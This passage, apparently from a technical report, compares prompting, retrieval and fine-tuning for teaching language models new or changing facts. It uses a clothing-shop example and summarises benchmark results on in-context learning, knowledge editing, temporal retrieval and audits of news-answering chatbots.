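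Genewein and colleagues give a general reason. If the initial probabilities of the different biases form a single hump or are flat (precisely, if the logarithm of the curve is concave), they will form a single hump after any sequence of flips. No sequence can therefore produce the mixture, which needs two separate peaks.

This proof doesn't strictly cover soft prompts, because their vectors don't correspond to any sequence of flips. Soft prompts improved the predictions in the experiments, but only changing the weights reached the best possible score. The fine-tuned networks still predicted well on sequences longer than the 50 flips used in tuning, but the change was permanent, so they were no longer suited to coins whose bias could take any value.

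The other limit is on tasks that are substantially new. Suppose a coin-trained network is shown heads and tails alternating four times. A person would guess that heads comes next. The network's formula uses only the totals, because order didn't matter in any of its pretraining tasks, so it gives heads a probability of (4 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.5, and would still do so after a thousand alternations. A coin with a bias of exactly 0.2137 isn't new in this sense, even if that bias never came up in pretraining, because it lies among the biases that did.

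### From coins to language models

A language model's pretraining includes textbooks on probability and many instructions followed by their results. If a user writes "This coin lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time, with equal chances", a capable model can work out the right prediction after ten heads. The coin networks could not make the right predictions for this mixture, partly because nobody could describe it to them.

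Genewein and colleagues discuss idealised predictors without this limit. If pretraining covers tasks in which the opening text is a program that specifies what follows, a prompt can set up any mixture by stating its program. A predictor that considers every possible program could be prompted to imitate any computable source of data, but nobody knows whether short prompts would be enough or whether they would have to be very long. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues found that a fixed Transformer can in principle run any program its prompt spells out. The limits of prompting therefore depend on how pretraining has prepared a model to treat text, and for commercial models nobody outside the developer knows that in detail.

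Experiments with actual language models give the Bayesian account partial support. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often started out favouring heads or tails. Given enough flips, the models updated their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and most of the remaining error came from that initial preference. But flips in the context had more influence than an explicit statement of the coin's bias, which weakens the suggestion that a description can replace examples, at least for these models.

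*BayesBench* (2026) repeated the test on newer models, with 100 flips of coins that landed heads 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. The predictions usually moved in the right direction. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50 per cent, while larger models often became far too confident, with predictions near 0 or 100 per cent.

Dherin and colleagues review several experiments on whether examples teach a model anything or only indicate the task. Min and others found in 2022 that randomly labelling the examples did not greatly reduce performance. If a model classifies film reviews almost as well after reading randomly labelled examples, it probably isn't learning from the labels what counts as a positive review. Wei and others later found that the result depends on the model's size, with larger models starting to follow swapped labels. Raventós and others linked learning from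 examples to how varied the pretraining tasks were.

### Knowledge that is new to the model

The clearest test is to give a model a context it can't have seen before. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 such contexts, written or adapted by experts. The contexts include the laws of an invented country, a new programming language and manuals for obscure products, and each took about 20 hours to prepare. The experts then wrote 1,899 tasks, with an average of about 17 marking criteria each.

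Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2 per cent, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. This improvement shows that frozen models can acquire and apply knowledge that their weights don't contain. Such a gain would be hard to explain if a prompt could only indicate which stored skill to use.

The scores are still low, and retrieval can't be the reason, because everything a model needed was already in its context. The average input was 10,400 tokens and the longest 65,000, far below the million or so that current models accept. Even so, Dou and colleagues found in case studies that weak reasoning over long contexts and trouble following instructions contributed to the failures. Many failures also occurred because models ignored the context. Some contexts deliberately contradict common knowledge, for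 instance by changing a scientific definition, so a model that relies on its weights instead will get those tasks wrong.

The models did worst when they had to work out a rule themselves, solving an average of 11.8 per cent of tasks that involved finding laws in experimental data or reasoning inside a simulated environment. *CL-bench Life* (2026), from the same research group, used group chats and fragmentary records of daily life. The best model solved 19.3 per cent of the 405 tasks.

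Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) suggest one cause in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. A model's internal activations can come to reflect a new pattern in its context even though the model can't use that pattern in a further task. Even the best commercial reasoning models they tested couldn't reliably use such patterns.

These results are for models from around the start of 2026 and earlier, and newer ones may do better. They also don't show that training would have worked where reading the contexts failed, because Dou and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on them.

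### How many examples a frozen model needs

Xu and colleagues give a theorem on when training should need fewer examples than retrieval. Suppose the clothing shop has 100 promotional offers and customers may combine any two, which makes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs. Head office sets each pair's total discount by an unpublished rule. The shop's software stores n pairs with their correct discounts and retrieves whichever examples seem useful.

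The theorem assumes that the frozen model always gets a stored pair right, but that its accuracy on other pairs can't exceed some level ᾱ, whatever examples it reads. With N pairs in total, its overall accuracy is then at most

n/N + (1 − n/N) × ᾱ

For this to reach a target of 1 − δ, the number of stored pairs must satisfy

n ≥ N × (1 − δ − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ)

If the model gets 60 per cent of unseen pairs right and the shop wants 90 per cent overall, the fraction is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The shop needs 0.75 × 4,950 = 3,712.5 pairs, so it must store at least 3,713. The requirement depends heavily on ᾱ:

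| Accuracy on unseen pairs | Stored pairs needed for 90 per cent overall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4,455 |
| 60% | 3,713 |
| 80% | 2,475 |
| 89% | 450 |
| 90% or more | 0 |

A suitable trained learner needs a number of examples on the order of

(d log(1/δ) + log(1/β))/δ

where d measures the complexity of the family of rules that the learner considers, and β is the acceptable chance of failure. This number doesn't depend on how many pairs there are. For the simplest family, with d = 1, an error of 10 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the expression comes to about 53. The theorem leaves out a constant multiplier, so 53 isn't a precise prediction, but the difference grows with the number of offers. Doubling the offers to 200 would roughly quadruple the number of pairs the shop has to store.

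The comparison depends on the assumption about ᾱ. If head office adds a page with the rule "Apply the larger discount first, then half of the smaller one", the model can calculate every pair without a stored example for each. It can also do this if it infers the rule from a few examples. Xu and colleagues state that the bound no longer applies in these cases, and that more examples or better prompts, such as ones that break a problem into steps, can raise ᾱ.

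A worked example from Xu and colleagues shows how fragile the assumption can be. Each concept is a number, and the answer for a and b is the remainder when ab + c is divided by a prime number p, with c kept secret. If p is 101 and the answer for 7 and 9 is 70, then c must be 70 − 63 = 7. The answer for 8 and 12 is then the remainder of 96 + 7 = 103, which is 2. A learner that knows the form of the rule needs only one example to find c, but a frozen model that finds the form in its context can do the same subtraction. Xu and colleagues assume that language models are bad at this arithmetic when p is large, but that is doubtful for a model that can write out its working or run a calculator.

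At the opposite extreme, head office might have picked every discount at random. If there are ten possible discounts, neither the frozen model nor a trained one can do better than 10 per cent on unseen pairs, because there is no rule to learn. In the formula, d becomes as large as the number of pairs. Training therefore has the advantage only when it can find a rule from the examples that the frozen model can't infer from its context.

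It is unclear how often that happens. Xu and colleagues originally made a general argument that frozen models would fall short on rules with some structure, but they corrected it. There may be too few examples to identify the right rule, yet the candidate rules may disagree on so few pairs that choosing the wrong one hardly matters. Xu and colleagues now say ᾱ has to be measured for each task unless stricter conditions hold. They also cite a 2023 study by Mosbach and others, who compared fine-tuning and in-context learning using the same models and examples and found that the two generalised about equally well to new kinds of data.

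The theorem also assumes that fine-tuning behaves like its ideal learner. A real model trained on 53 pairs might memorise them instead of finding the rule.

### Tacit knowledge, pictures and sound

Aubakirova and Bornstein give another reason for changing the weights after release. They argue that in-context learning is enough when the answer already exists somewhere, but not for knowledge "too tacit to express in language". The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote of such knowledge in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced clerk at the clothing shop might see at once that a returned coat has been worn, without being able to explain how they can tell.

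A prompt can convey this knowledge without words, because many models accept images and some accept sound. The shop could put 50 photographs of returned coats into the context, each marked with the clerk's verdict, followed by a photograph of the new coat. It could also supply recordings of phone calls, which preserve a customer's tone of voice, unlike transcripts. Dherin and colleagues' theorem covers contexts made of images as well as text. Innocenti and Achour note that large vision models also learn from examples in their input.

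Language models can also pick up patterns in data that nobody has described. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Deletang and others, who found that pretrained language models compress images and audio surprisingly well. A compressor uses −log₂ p bits for an item it gave probability p, so it does well only by predicting each piece from the pieces before it. Soft prompts can also supply information that isn't in words. Engineers could tune one on the clerk's past decisions, though this would involve training, and its vectors would probably have no clear translation into English.

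So the claim is false if it means that a prompt can hold only what people can put into words. One better version is that the experience behind a skill may be too long to fit. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, a million tokens of screenshots cover at most half an hour of work at a computer. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes at least 16 million tokens, and a clerk's judgement may rest on years of such days. Epoch AI expects longer contexts to help, so this limit depends on the size of the context window and could change.

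A model given raw examples, such as photographs with verdicts, has to work out the rule itself, and finding rules in data was among the things models did worst in CL-bench. The benchmark *CLBench-V* (2026) tests this kind of learning with images. It separates finding the relevant evidence in a picture, applying new information and learning new knowledge, because a model that overlooks a worn cuff has a different problem from one that notices it and draws the wrong conclusion.

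Some knowledge is called tacit only because nobody has written it down. *PRAXIS* (2026), a study of agents that write software, describes unstated agreements between parts of a program. One agent that didn't know of such an agreement confidently submitted well-formed code that failed every test. A sentence in the context might have prevented this, but the agent had no sign that anything was missing, so it had no reason to search for it. Models can help write such sentences. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can infer what experts know from their decisions and turn it into steps for beginners. So words may be able to convey a skill even when an expert can't explain it.

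Some knowledge may also be impossible to supply through either a prompt or training. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) discusses activities such as humour and writing a genuine love letter, where a social group keeps changing what counts as doing it well. Keeping up requires staying involved with the group. A fixed model with last year's prompt would fall behind, as would a model fine-tuned on last year's examples. The paper suggests leaving more of the work to people for such tasks.

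## Keeping facts current by retrieval and by retraining

When the clothing shop's staff replace the old returns page in the index, the next customer who asks can get the new answer, because the retriever searches again for every question. The model's weights keep the old 30-day period until somebody retrains the model.

Lewis and colleagues tested this with their original RAG system. They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, and listed 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between those dates. They then asked the system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index, without changing the model's weights.

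| Index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The questions carry no date, so the switch from the old leaders to the new ones came from the index alone. But with the 2018 index, the system could rarely name the leaders of 2016. That is fine for questions about the present, but older facts can still matter. A customer who ordered a coat in October, before the shop changed its policy, may still be entitled to 30 days, but a chatbot with only the new page will tell them 14.

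### Adding, replacing and propagating facts

If the shop opens a branch in Leeds, its chatbot needs a *new fact*. Nothing already stored contradicts it, so the shop can add a page.

The shorter refund period is a *replaced fact*. Answers about today's orders must no longer use the old period, but it must remain available for orders it covered.

The change also has consequences that aren't on the returns page. A coat delivered on 5 December as a Christmas present must now be returned by 19 December, so the line "they can always exchange it after Christmas" in a gift guide is now wrong. Working out such consequences is called propagating the fact.

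Experiments on keeping models current test these needs in different proportions, which partly explains why some favour retrieval and others favour training.

### Facts that keep changing

In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) followed facts that changed repeatedly between 1 January 2024 and 31 October 2025. They used Wikipedia to collect 513 facts in ten fields, such as company leadership, sports transfers and economic policy, and stored each one as a subject, a relation, an object and a date. Seven of the facts record who was the world's richest person. In the first half of 2024 the title passed from Elon Musk to Bernard Arnault, then to Jeff Bezos, back to Arnault and back to Musk. Larry Ellison then held it for one day in September 2025.

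The benchmark has five types of question:

- 111 historical questions about events before 2024, such as who was the richest person in March 2014
- 513 single-date questions, such as who was the richest person on 20 August 2025
- 218 questions that cover several dates, such as who held the title at any point in 2024
- 59 questions that combine several sources, such as which company's rising share price cost Musk the title on 10 September 2025
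- 817 commonsense questions from an existing test, TruthfulQA, to check whether an update had damaged the model

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, which are old models with knowledge cutoffs in 2023. The experiment needed models that hadn't seen the events. Current models would already know many of the answers and are better at using search results, so the scores are out of date. The differences between methods are more informative. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B, the only model whose weights the researchers changed.

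| Method | Historical | Single date | Several dates | Several sources | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 46 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 46 |
| ROME (knowledge editing) | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| MEMIT (knowledge editing) | 25 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 43 |
| WISE (knowledge editing) | 47 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 47 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35 | 71 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Plain RAG | 11 | 80 | 40 | 17 | 45 |
| RAG with repeated searches | 6 | 65 | 47 | 32 | 48 |
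| Chronos | 50 | 92 | 64 | 61 | 51 |

LoRA fine-tuning did nearly as well as plain RAG on single-date questions. Each of those questions comes from one of the 513 facts, so training can put a few hundred new facts into the weights. But the fine-tuned model could almost never list the values a fact had taken over time, although it had trained on all of them.

The knowledge editing methods barely helped, and WISE illustrates why dated facts are hard for them. Liu and colleagues asked a model edited with WISE who the richest person was on five dates in 2024, and it answered "Elon Musk" every time. That was right for January 1 and June 8 but wrong for the three dates in between. Overwriting the old value suits questions about the present, but these edits left the model with the same answer for every date.

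### Why retrieval lost the past

Plain RAG cut Llama's accuracy on historical questions from 46 to 11 per cent (from 51 correct answers to 12). GPT-4o's accuracy fell further, from 61 to 10 per cent. Neither drop can be due to forgetting, because the models' weights were frozen.

This happened because the store held only facts from 2024 and 2025, and the prompt instructed the model to answer using only the retrieved facts. For a question about March 2014, the retriever returned the closest match in the store, a list of people who held the title ten years later. The model may well have had the right answer, Bill Gates, in its weights, but the prompt did not allow the model to use it.

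An experiment with Chronos, the researchers' own retrieval system, supports this explanation. Before answering, Chronos has the model generate dated facts from its weights about the period in question, and adds them to the retrieved ones. GPT-4o answered 64 per cent of the historical questions correctly with this step and 6 per cent without it. On the newer facts, the step lowered accuracy by about 1 to 2 points.

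The drop therefore comes from this particular store and prompt, and an engineer could fix it by adding older documents or by letting the model answer from its weights. The smaller drop after LoRA fine-tuning, from 46 to 35 per cent, comes from the training itself, which changed answers the model used to get right.

### Questions that need several facts

Retrieval was also less reliable when a question needed more than one fact. The store has seven entries for the richest person, and each search returned four. A list of the 2024 titleholders is wrong without Bezos, but only one of the seven entries names him, so a search can easily miss it.

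The question about the share price is harder. Its answer is Oracle, because Ellison overtook Musk on the day Oracle's shares surged to $328. The question mentions neither Ellison nor Oracle, so a search for its words may not find both facts. The link between them, that Ellison co-founded Oracle in 1977, wasn't in the store, so plain RAG's instruction to use only retrieved facts excluded it.

Letting the model search up to three times raised Llama's score on these questions from 17 to 32 per cent and GPT-4o's from 25 to 46. Chronos picks out the people and things in the question, searches for each one separately and sorts the results by date. The model then either runs another search or supplies a missing fact itself, as it did with the link between Ellison and Oracle. Finally, the model receives the facts both as a general timeline and as a separate history for each person or thing. GPT-4o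 scored 71 per cent with the full system and 51 per cent without the separate histories.

That 20-point difference comes from only 12 answers out of 59. Liu and colleagues designed both the benchmark and Chronos, and Chronos calls the model several times per question, while plain RAG calls it once. Still, these old models did far better with the same frozen weights once they received the facts in order, so a large part of plain RAG's failure came from how it gathered and presented the facts.

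### Adding dates to the search score

Ordinary embeddings don't distinguish well between old and new versions of a page. When a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions have almost the same cosine similarity to a question about the policy, according to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The clothing shop's two returns pages had the same problem.

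Chronos adds a second term to the score:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × exp(−Δ/τ)

Here Δ is the number of days between the passage's date and the period the question is about, or zero if the date falls within that period. The constant α sets the weight given to meaning relative to time, and τ sets how quickly a passage's score falls as Δ grows.

Take α = 0.7 and τ = 100 days. A passage with a similarity of 0.80 from inside the period scores

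0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86

A passage with a higher similarity, 0.90, that is 300 days off scores

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × exp(−3) ≈ 0.63 + 0.01 = 0.64

The passage from the right period scores much higher. With Liu and colleagues' settings, α = 0.75 and τ = 180 days, it still scores higher, at 0.85 to 0.72. Removing the time term from Chronos lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 4 points on single-date questions, 9 on those with several dates and 12 on those with several sources.

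*Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026) describes TempRALM, which applied the idea before Chronos by favouring passages dated close to the time of the query. Another approach, described in *Efficient Temporal-aware Matryoshka Adaptation for Temporal Information Retrieval* (2026), is to train the embedding model itself to represent time.

The formula can rank a fact that wasn't yet true above one that was, as in a benchmark question about the richest person on 20 August 2025. Musk held the title that day, and his entry is dated 8 June 2024, 438 days earlier. Ellison's entry is dated 10 September 2025, only 21 days *after* the date in the question. If both entries are equally similar to the question, Ellison's scores about 0.24 higher. A fact's date marks only when it became true, and a fact can stay true for years. The model can still answer correctly if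 both entries reach its context, since their dates show that Musk held the title until September.

The right balance between meaning and time also depends on the questions. Liu and colleagues found that Chronos wasn't very sensitive to its settings, but *TEMPS* (2026), which describes another time-aware retriever, reports that the best values for this balance were 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 on three benchmarks. Sorting purely by date is worse because, as *When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns, it can sacrifice relevance. For example, the shop's newest page may be about shoe care when the question is about something else.

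A more direct remedy is to record which page replaced which. VersionRAG, a system that stores documents as a graph of their versions, answered 90 per cent of the questions in a test of changing documents, against 58 per cent for plain RAG. The shop could similarly give each returns page a start and end date, so that the software could pick the page in force when the customer placed the order. If the shop goes back to 30 days for the January sales, it needs a third entry with its own dates. A rule against restoring retired values would protect the store when software reads an old page by mistake, but it would also block this genuine change.

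### Half a million updates

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built WikiBigEdit, which tests far more than a few hundred facts. They compared successive copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned the changes into 506,035 question-answer pairs. They fed these in eight batches to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Mistral. Before this, the models could not answer about 82 per cent of the questions.

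Three methods that edit weights at particular places in the model (ROME, a variant of ROME, and MEMIT) broke the model within a few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 updates the edited model was no better than the unedited one.

Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, but accuracy then declined, eventually to its starting level or below. Blending the adapter's old and new weights after each batch, so that each batch moved them only part of the way, gave slower gains at first but kept working across all eight batches.

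RAG did best by a wide margin, and answering took at most twice as long. It answered almost all the original questions correctly, 79 per cent when the researchers reworded them, and 66 per cent when they rewrote them in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. But this was an easy test for a retriever, because the store contained the benchmark's own questions and answers, whereas a company's documents rarely contain its customers' questions word for word. On the original questions, the software only had to find an identical entry.

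Retrieval also showed something like forgetting. Accuracy on reworded questions from earlier batches fell as later batches arrived. The stored facts had not changed, but each search returned only two entries, and more and more entries competed for those two places.

RAG was hardly better than the original model on questions that joined two updated facts. For example, podcasts are named after the iPod, and Apple makes the iPod. A question that joins these facts asks who makes the product that podcasts are named after, without mentioning the iPod. The retriever found both facts for only 10 per cent of such questions, and even then the models usually failed to combine them. These were small models making one search per question. A current model that can search for the iPod after reading the first fact should do better.

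### Training on newer web pages

Fine-tuning on a list of questions and answers requires knowing which facts have changed. Continued pretraining avoids this by training on recent text in bulk. Öncel, Ali and colleagues tried it in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) on six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used 6 billion tokens of educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff, and tested the models on questions drawn from daily news.

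Five of the six models improved on events after their cutoff. The average gain was 0.043 in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every possible answer equal weight. Five also improved on events before the cutoff (the average gain across all six was 0.027), and average scores on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of where they started. The researchers attribute this mainly to overlap in the data. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the web addresses in the new crawls had never appeared in an earlier one, so the training also repeated old material. The LoRA model in Liu and colleagues' experiment trained only on new facts, which may be why it lost so much history.

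The average gains combine answers that became right with others that became wrong. On true-or-false questions about later events, the model that gained most, OLMo2-7B, got 25.3 per cent newly right and 13.1 per cent newly wrong, for a net gain of 12.2 points. Öncel and colleagues estimate that, across all the settings they tried, the models lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each one gained. Some of these changes are probably guesswork, since a small change in the weights can flip an answer the model was never sure of. But anyone who retrains a model this way can't assume that an answer they checked beforehand is still right.

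The gains were also small for any particular fact. Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 11 to 71 per cent when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on specific facts, gained only 1.9 points on true-or-false questions about later events and 3.1 on multiple-choice ones. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but general web text seldom mentions any one event many times. Continued pretraining on the open web suits a model whose general knowledge of the world is out of date, but it would be a poor way to teach a model a specific fact such as one shop's refund period.

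### From a fact to its consequences

A model can repeat a new fact and still give answers based on the old one. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a model that has memorised that the clothing chain H&M left Russia, but still recommends H&M to someone who wants to shop in Moscow.

Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *MedKIT*, measured this gap with findings from cancer trials. A typical finding is that the drug combination FULV is inferior to IFL for colon cancer after surgery. The researchers gave five models 283 such findings from 2025 onwards, in 48 weekly batches, using 12 methods. They then asked about each finding in increasingly indirect ways. The table shows the percentage-point change in score for three approaches.

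| Question | Fine-tuning methods, average | MEMOIR (editing with added memory) | BM25 retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | +49 | +60 | +11 |
| Same comparison, reworded | +36 | +51 | about 0 |
| Drugs in reverse order | +19 | +14 | about 0 |
| Open question comparing the drugs | about 0 | −1 | about 0 |
| Treatment recommendation | about 0 | −2 | about 0 |

Training changed the weights enough for the models to repeat the finding, but much of the gain disappeared when the question named the drugs in the opposite order, even though "FULV is inferior to IFL" and "IFL is superior to FULV" mean the same thing. The gain did not carry over at all to treatment recommendations, which are the reason for the update. The models also lost 20 to 30 points on earlier findings as they were trained on later batches.

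Retrieval looks even worse on MedKIT, in contrast to WikiBigEdit, mainly because the retriever had to find the abstract of the study behind each finding. BM25 put the right evidence in its top three results only about 40 per cent of the time. Placing the correct evidence directly in the context raised scores by 20 to 50 points on every kind of question, including the recommendations. So these frozen models could often work out the consequences of a finding in their context, and the weight updates never gave them that ability. The models had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might work out more from findings trained into its weights.

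Updating one fact in a model's weights can also cause errors about connected facts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that correct answers became wrong up to five links away from the updated fact, and that this long-range damage was greater in larger models.

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* (2026) introduces ImprintBench, which extends such tests to news events, changes in open-source software and the histories of individual users. The benchmark separates six abilities: taking in a new fact, updating an old one, recognising an indirect reference to a fact, combining it with others, bringing it up when a question only implies that it matters, and recognising what the system doesn't know. Both retrieval and training failed systematically.

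Retrieval can miss facts whose relevance is only implied, because the search starts from the words of the question. Suppose a customer writes, "I'd like the green coat for my sister's Christmas present. Can you deliver it on 5 December?" The retriever will probably return pages about delivery and gift wrapping. The customer doesn't mention returns, so the model may never see that the sister would have only until 19 December to send the coat back. The shop can partly fix this when it changes the policy by having a model read the new returns page, look for other pages that depend on the refund period, and add the early deadline to the delivery page and the gift guide. A search about Christmas deliveries can then find the deadline.

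## Where answers built on retrieved text go wrong

An answer built on retrieved text is reliable only if six conditions hold. The evidence must exist, and the search must find it. The evidence must also be current and sufficient to settle the question. The model must read it correctly and follow it even when the model's weights favour a different answer.

Suppose the clothing shop's search finds any page it needs 90 per cent of the time, and the model uses a page correctly 95 per cent of the time once it has it. For a question that needs one page, the chance of a properly supported answer is

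0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

or about 86 per cent. The customer with the coat from the airport branch needs three pages: the returns page, the list of branches and the franchise rules. If the model can misread each page separately, the chance falls to 0.855³, or about 63 per cent. If it reads all three together and goes wrong 5 per cent of the time overall, the chance is 0.90³ × 0.95, or about 69 per cent.

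These figures assume that failures are independent, which they rarely are. If the three pages always failed on the same questions, the chance that all three succeed would be 86 per cent, the same as for one page. If no question ever had more than one failure, the chance would be 1 − 3 × 0.145, or about 57 per cent. Answers that depend on many conditions can fail often even when each condition is usually met. If each of the six conditions held 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 83 per cent of answers would pass.

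An answer can also be right when a step in the retrieval process has failed, because the model had already learned the answer in training or guessed correctly. The original RAG system sometimes produced such answers. Accuracy alone can therefore make retrieval look more reliable than it is.

### Audits of assistants that search the web

Testing a finished product measures every step at once, from retrieval to the final answer. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a large test of this kind, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

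Forty-five per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Problems with sourcing were the most common, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant. Out-of-date information was common. When asked who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

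The broadcasters had a stake in the result because they were judging how assistants treated their own journalism. Each question also asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which probably produced some sourcing errors that an ordinary question wouldn't. The models are old by now, and they were already improving. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in December 2024 to 37 per cent in mid-2025.

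The closest later test is by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. For 14 days in February 2026, they gave six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had just published in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 per cent correctly, followed by Grok 4 (95.0), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4), GPT-5 (85.0) and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model (69.0).

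These scores don't show that the 45 per cent problem has gone away, because Suzgun and colleagues marked only whether the chatbot chose the right fact, while the journalists also marked sources, quotations and context. Having five answer options also makes a question easier, and in a one-day comparison without them, the best systems' scores fell by 11 to 13 per cent. BBC stories are also unusually easy to find on the web.

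When the researchers added a false detail to the question, chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 per cent on ordinary questions fell to between 19 and 70 per cent. The most easily misled one accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. A customer of the clothing shop might include a false detail by accident, asking how to use "your 60-day guarantee" when there has never been one. The chatbot that detected false details most often, 80 per cent of the time, came second in accuracy to one that detected them 59 per cent of the time but was better at finding the real story.

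Sometimes people ask about a claim before the evidence exists. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims and fake images before and after publishing articles that debunked them. Multiple models repeated misinformation both times. In a longer project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some models gave outdated facts as current, or presented the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

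The product built around the model also affects accuracy. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested how AI products respond to false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

### Finding a page and opening it

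In the February test, over 70 per cent of errors came from retrieving the wrong source or no relevant source. Once a chatbot had the right article, it almost always picked out the right answer. Every system did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79 per cent, compared with 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details.

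A search engine's results page shows only a short extract, or *snippet*, from each source. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) examined what happens when a model reads only these snippets. They questioned GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, about 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, too late for the models they tested to have learned the changes in training. In August they asked Luna to check the claim that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim, although Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss five months earlier.

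When Luna used its own web search, it opened no page 53.6 per cent of the time. To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues then gave every model the same saved list of ten results for each question, which always included a page with the right answer. The table shows percentages for five of the seven configurations. The first column covers plain questions only, and the other two combine all types of prompt.

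| Model | Correct answers | Searches with no page opened | Answers whose citation contradicts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.8 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4 | 13.4 | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| gemma-4-31b | 92.0 | 64.6 | 4.9 |
| qwen3-8b | 85.8 | 76.0 | 9.4 |

Across all seven models, answers were out of date 6.4 per cent of the time when the model had opened no pages, and 1.3 per cent when it had opened a page and cited it. For sports questions put to the open models, the figures were 20.2 and 2.1 per cent. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect that weaker models both open fewer pages and make more mistakes. A search snippet is often enough, since gemma-4-31b opened few pages and still got 92 per cent of plain questions right.

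### Old pages, passage order and length

A search that finds the new returns page will often find the old one too. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built a large test of this from successive copies of Wikipedia. Their search engine's top five results included a document with the current answer for 87 per cent of questions, and one with an outdated answer for 88 per cent. When the engine favoured recent documents, outdated answers appeared for 50 per cent of questions, but current answers also became less common, appearing for 70 per cent, perhaps because many old pages were still correct.

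The researchers then placed chosen passages in the context, each with the date it was last changed, and instructed the models to prefer the newest information. The table gives percentages for two models from 2024. A harmful answer is wrong or misleading, and the rest were some form of "I don't know." The unrelated passages resembled the question but didn't help answer it.

| Passages in the context | Llama 3.1 70B, right | Llama, harmful | Qwen 2.5 7B, right | Qwen, harmful |
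|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, 2 unrelated | 93.0 | 4.3 | 77.2 | 4.1 |
| Current and outdated, newest first | 90.1 | 6.2 | 42.1 | 34.3 |
| Current and outdated, oldest first | 75.1 | 14.0 | 70.0 | 8.5 |
| Same, newest first, 5 unrelated | 86.2 | 11.1 | 37.9 | 40.7 |
| Same, oldest first, 5 unrelated | 73.2 | 22.1 | 60.4 | 16.4 |

One outdated passage did more damage than several unrelated ones. The order of the passages mattered just as much. Llama did better with the newest passage first and Qwen with the newest passage last, so an engineer who tuned the order for one model could make the other much worse. Adding start and end dates to the shop's pages, as suggested earlier, would avoid the problem for any model.

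These results are now dated, as is most of the work on the "lost in the middle" problem, in which models made poor use of evidence far from either end of a long context. Newer models accept far longer inputs, but position still affects them. An agent receives the question first and then many pages of search results, so the question ends up far back in the context. Walters and colleagues repeated the full prompt after each page that a model opened, and changed nothing else. This corrected 41 of 157 failed attempts to find the one outdated line in a sheet of facts. The share of failures corrected ranged from 4.5 per cent for one model to 57.1 per cent for another.

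### Too little evidence and no refusal

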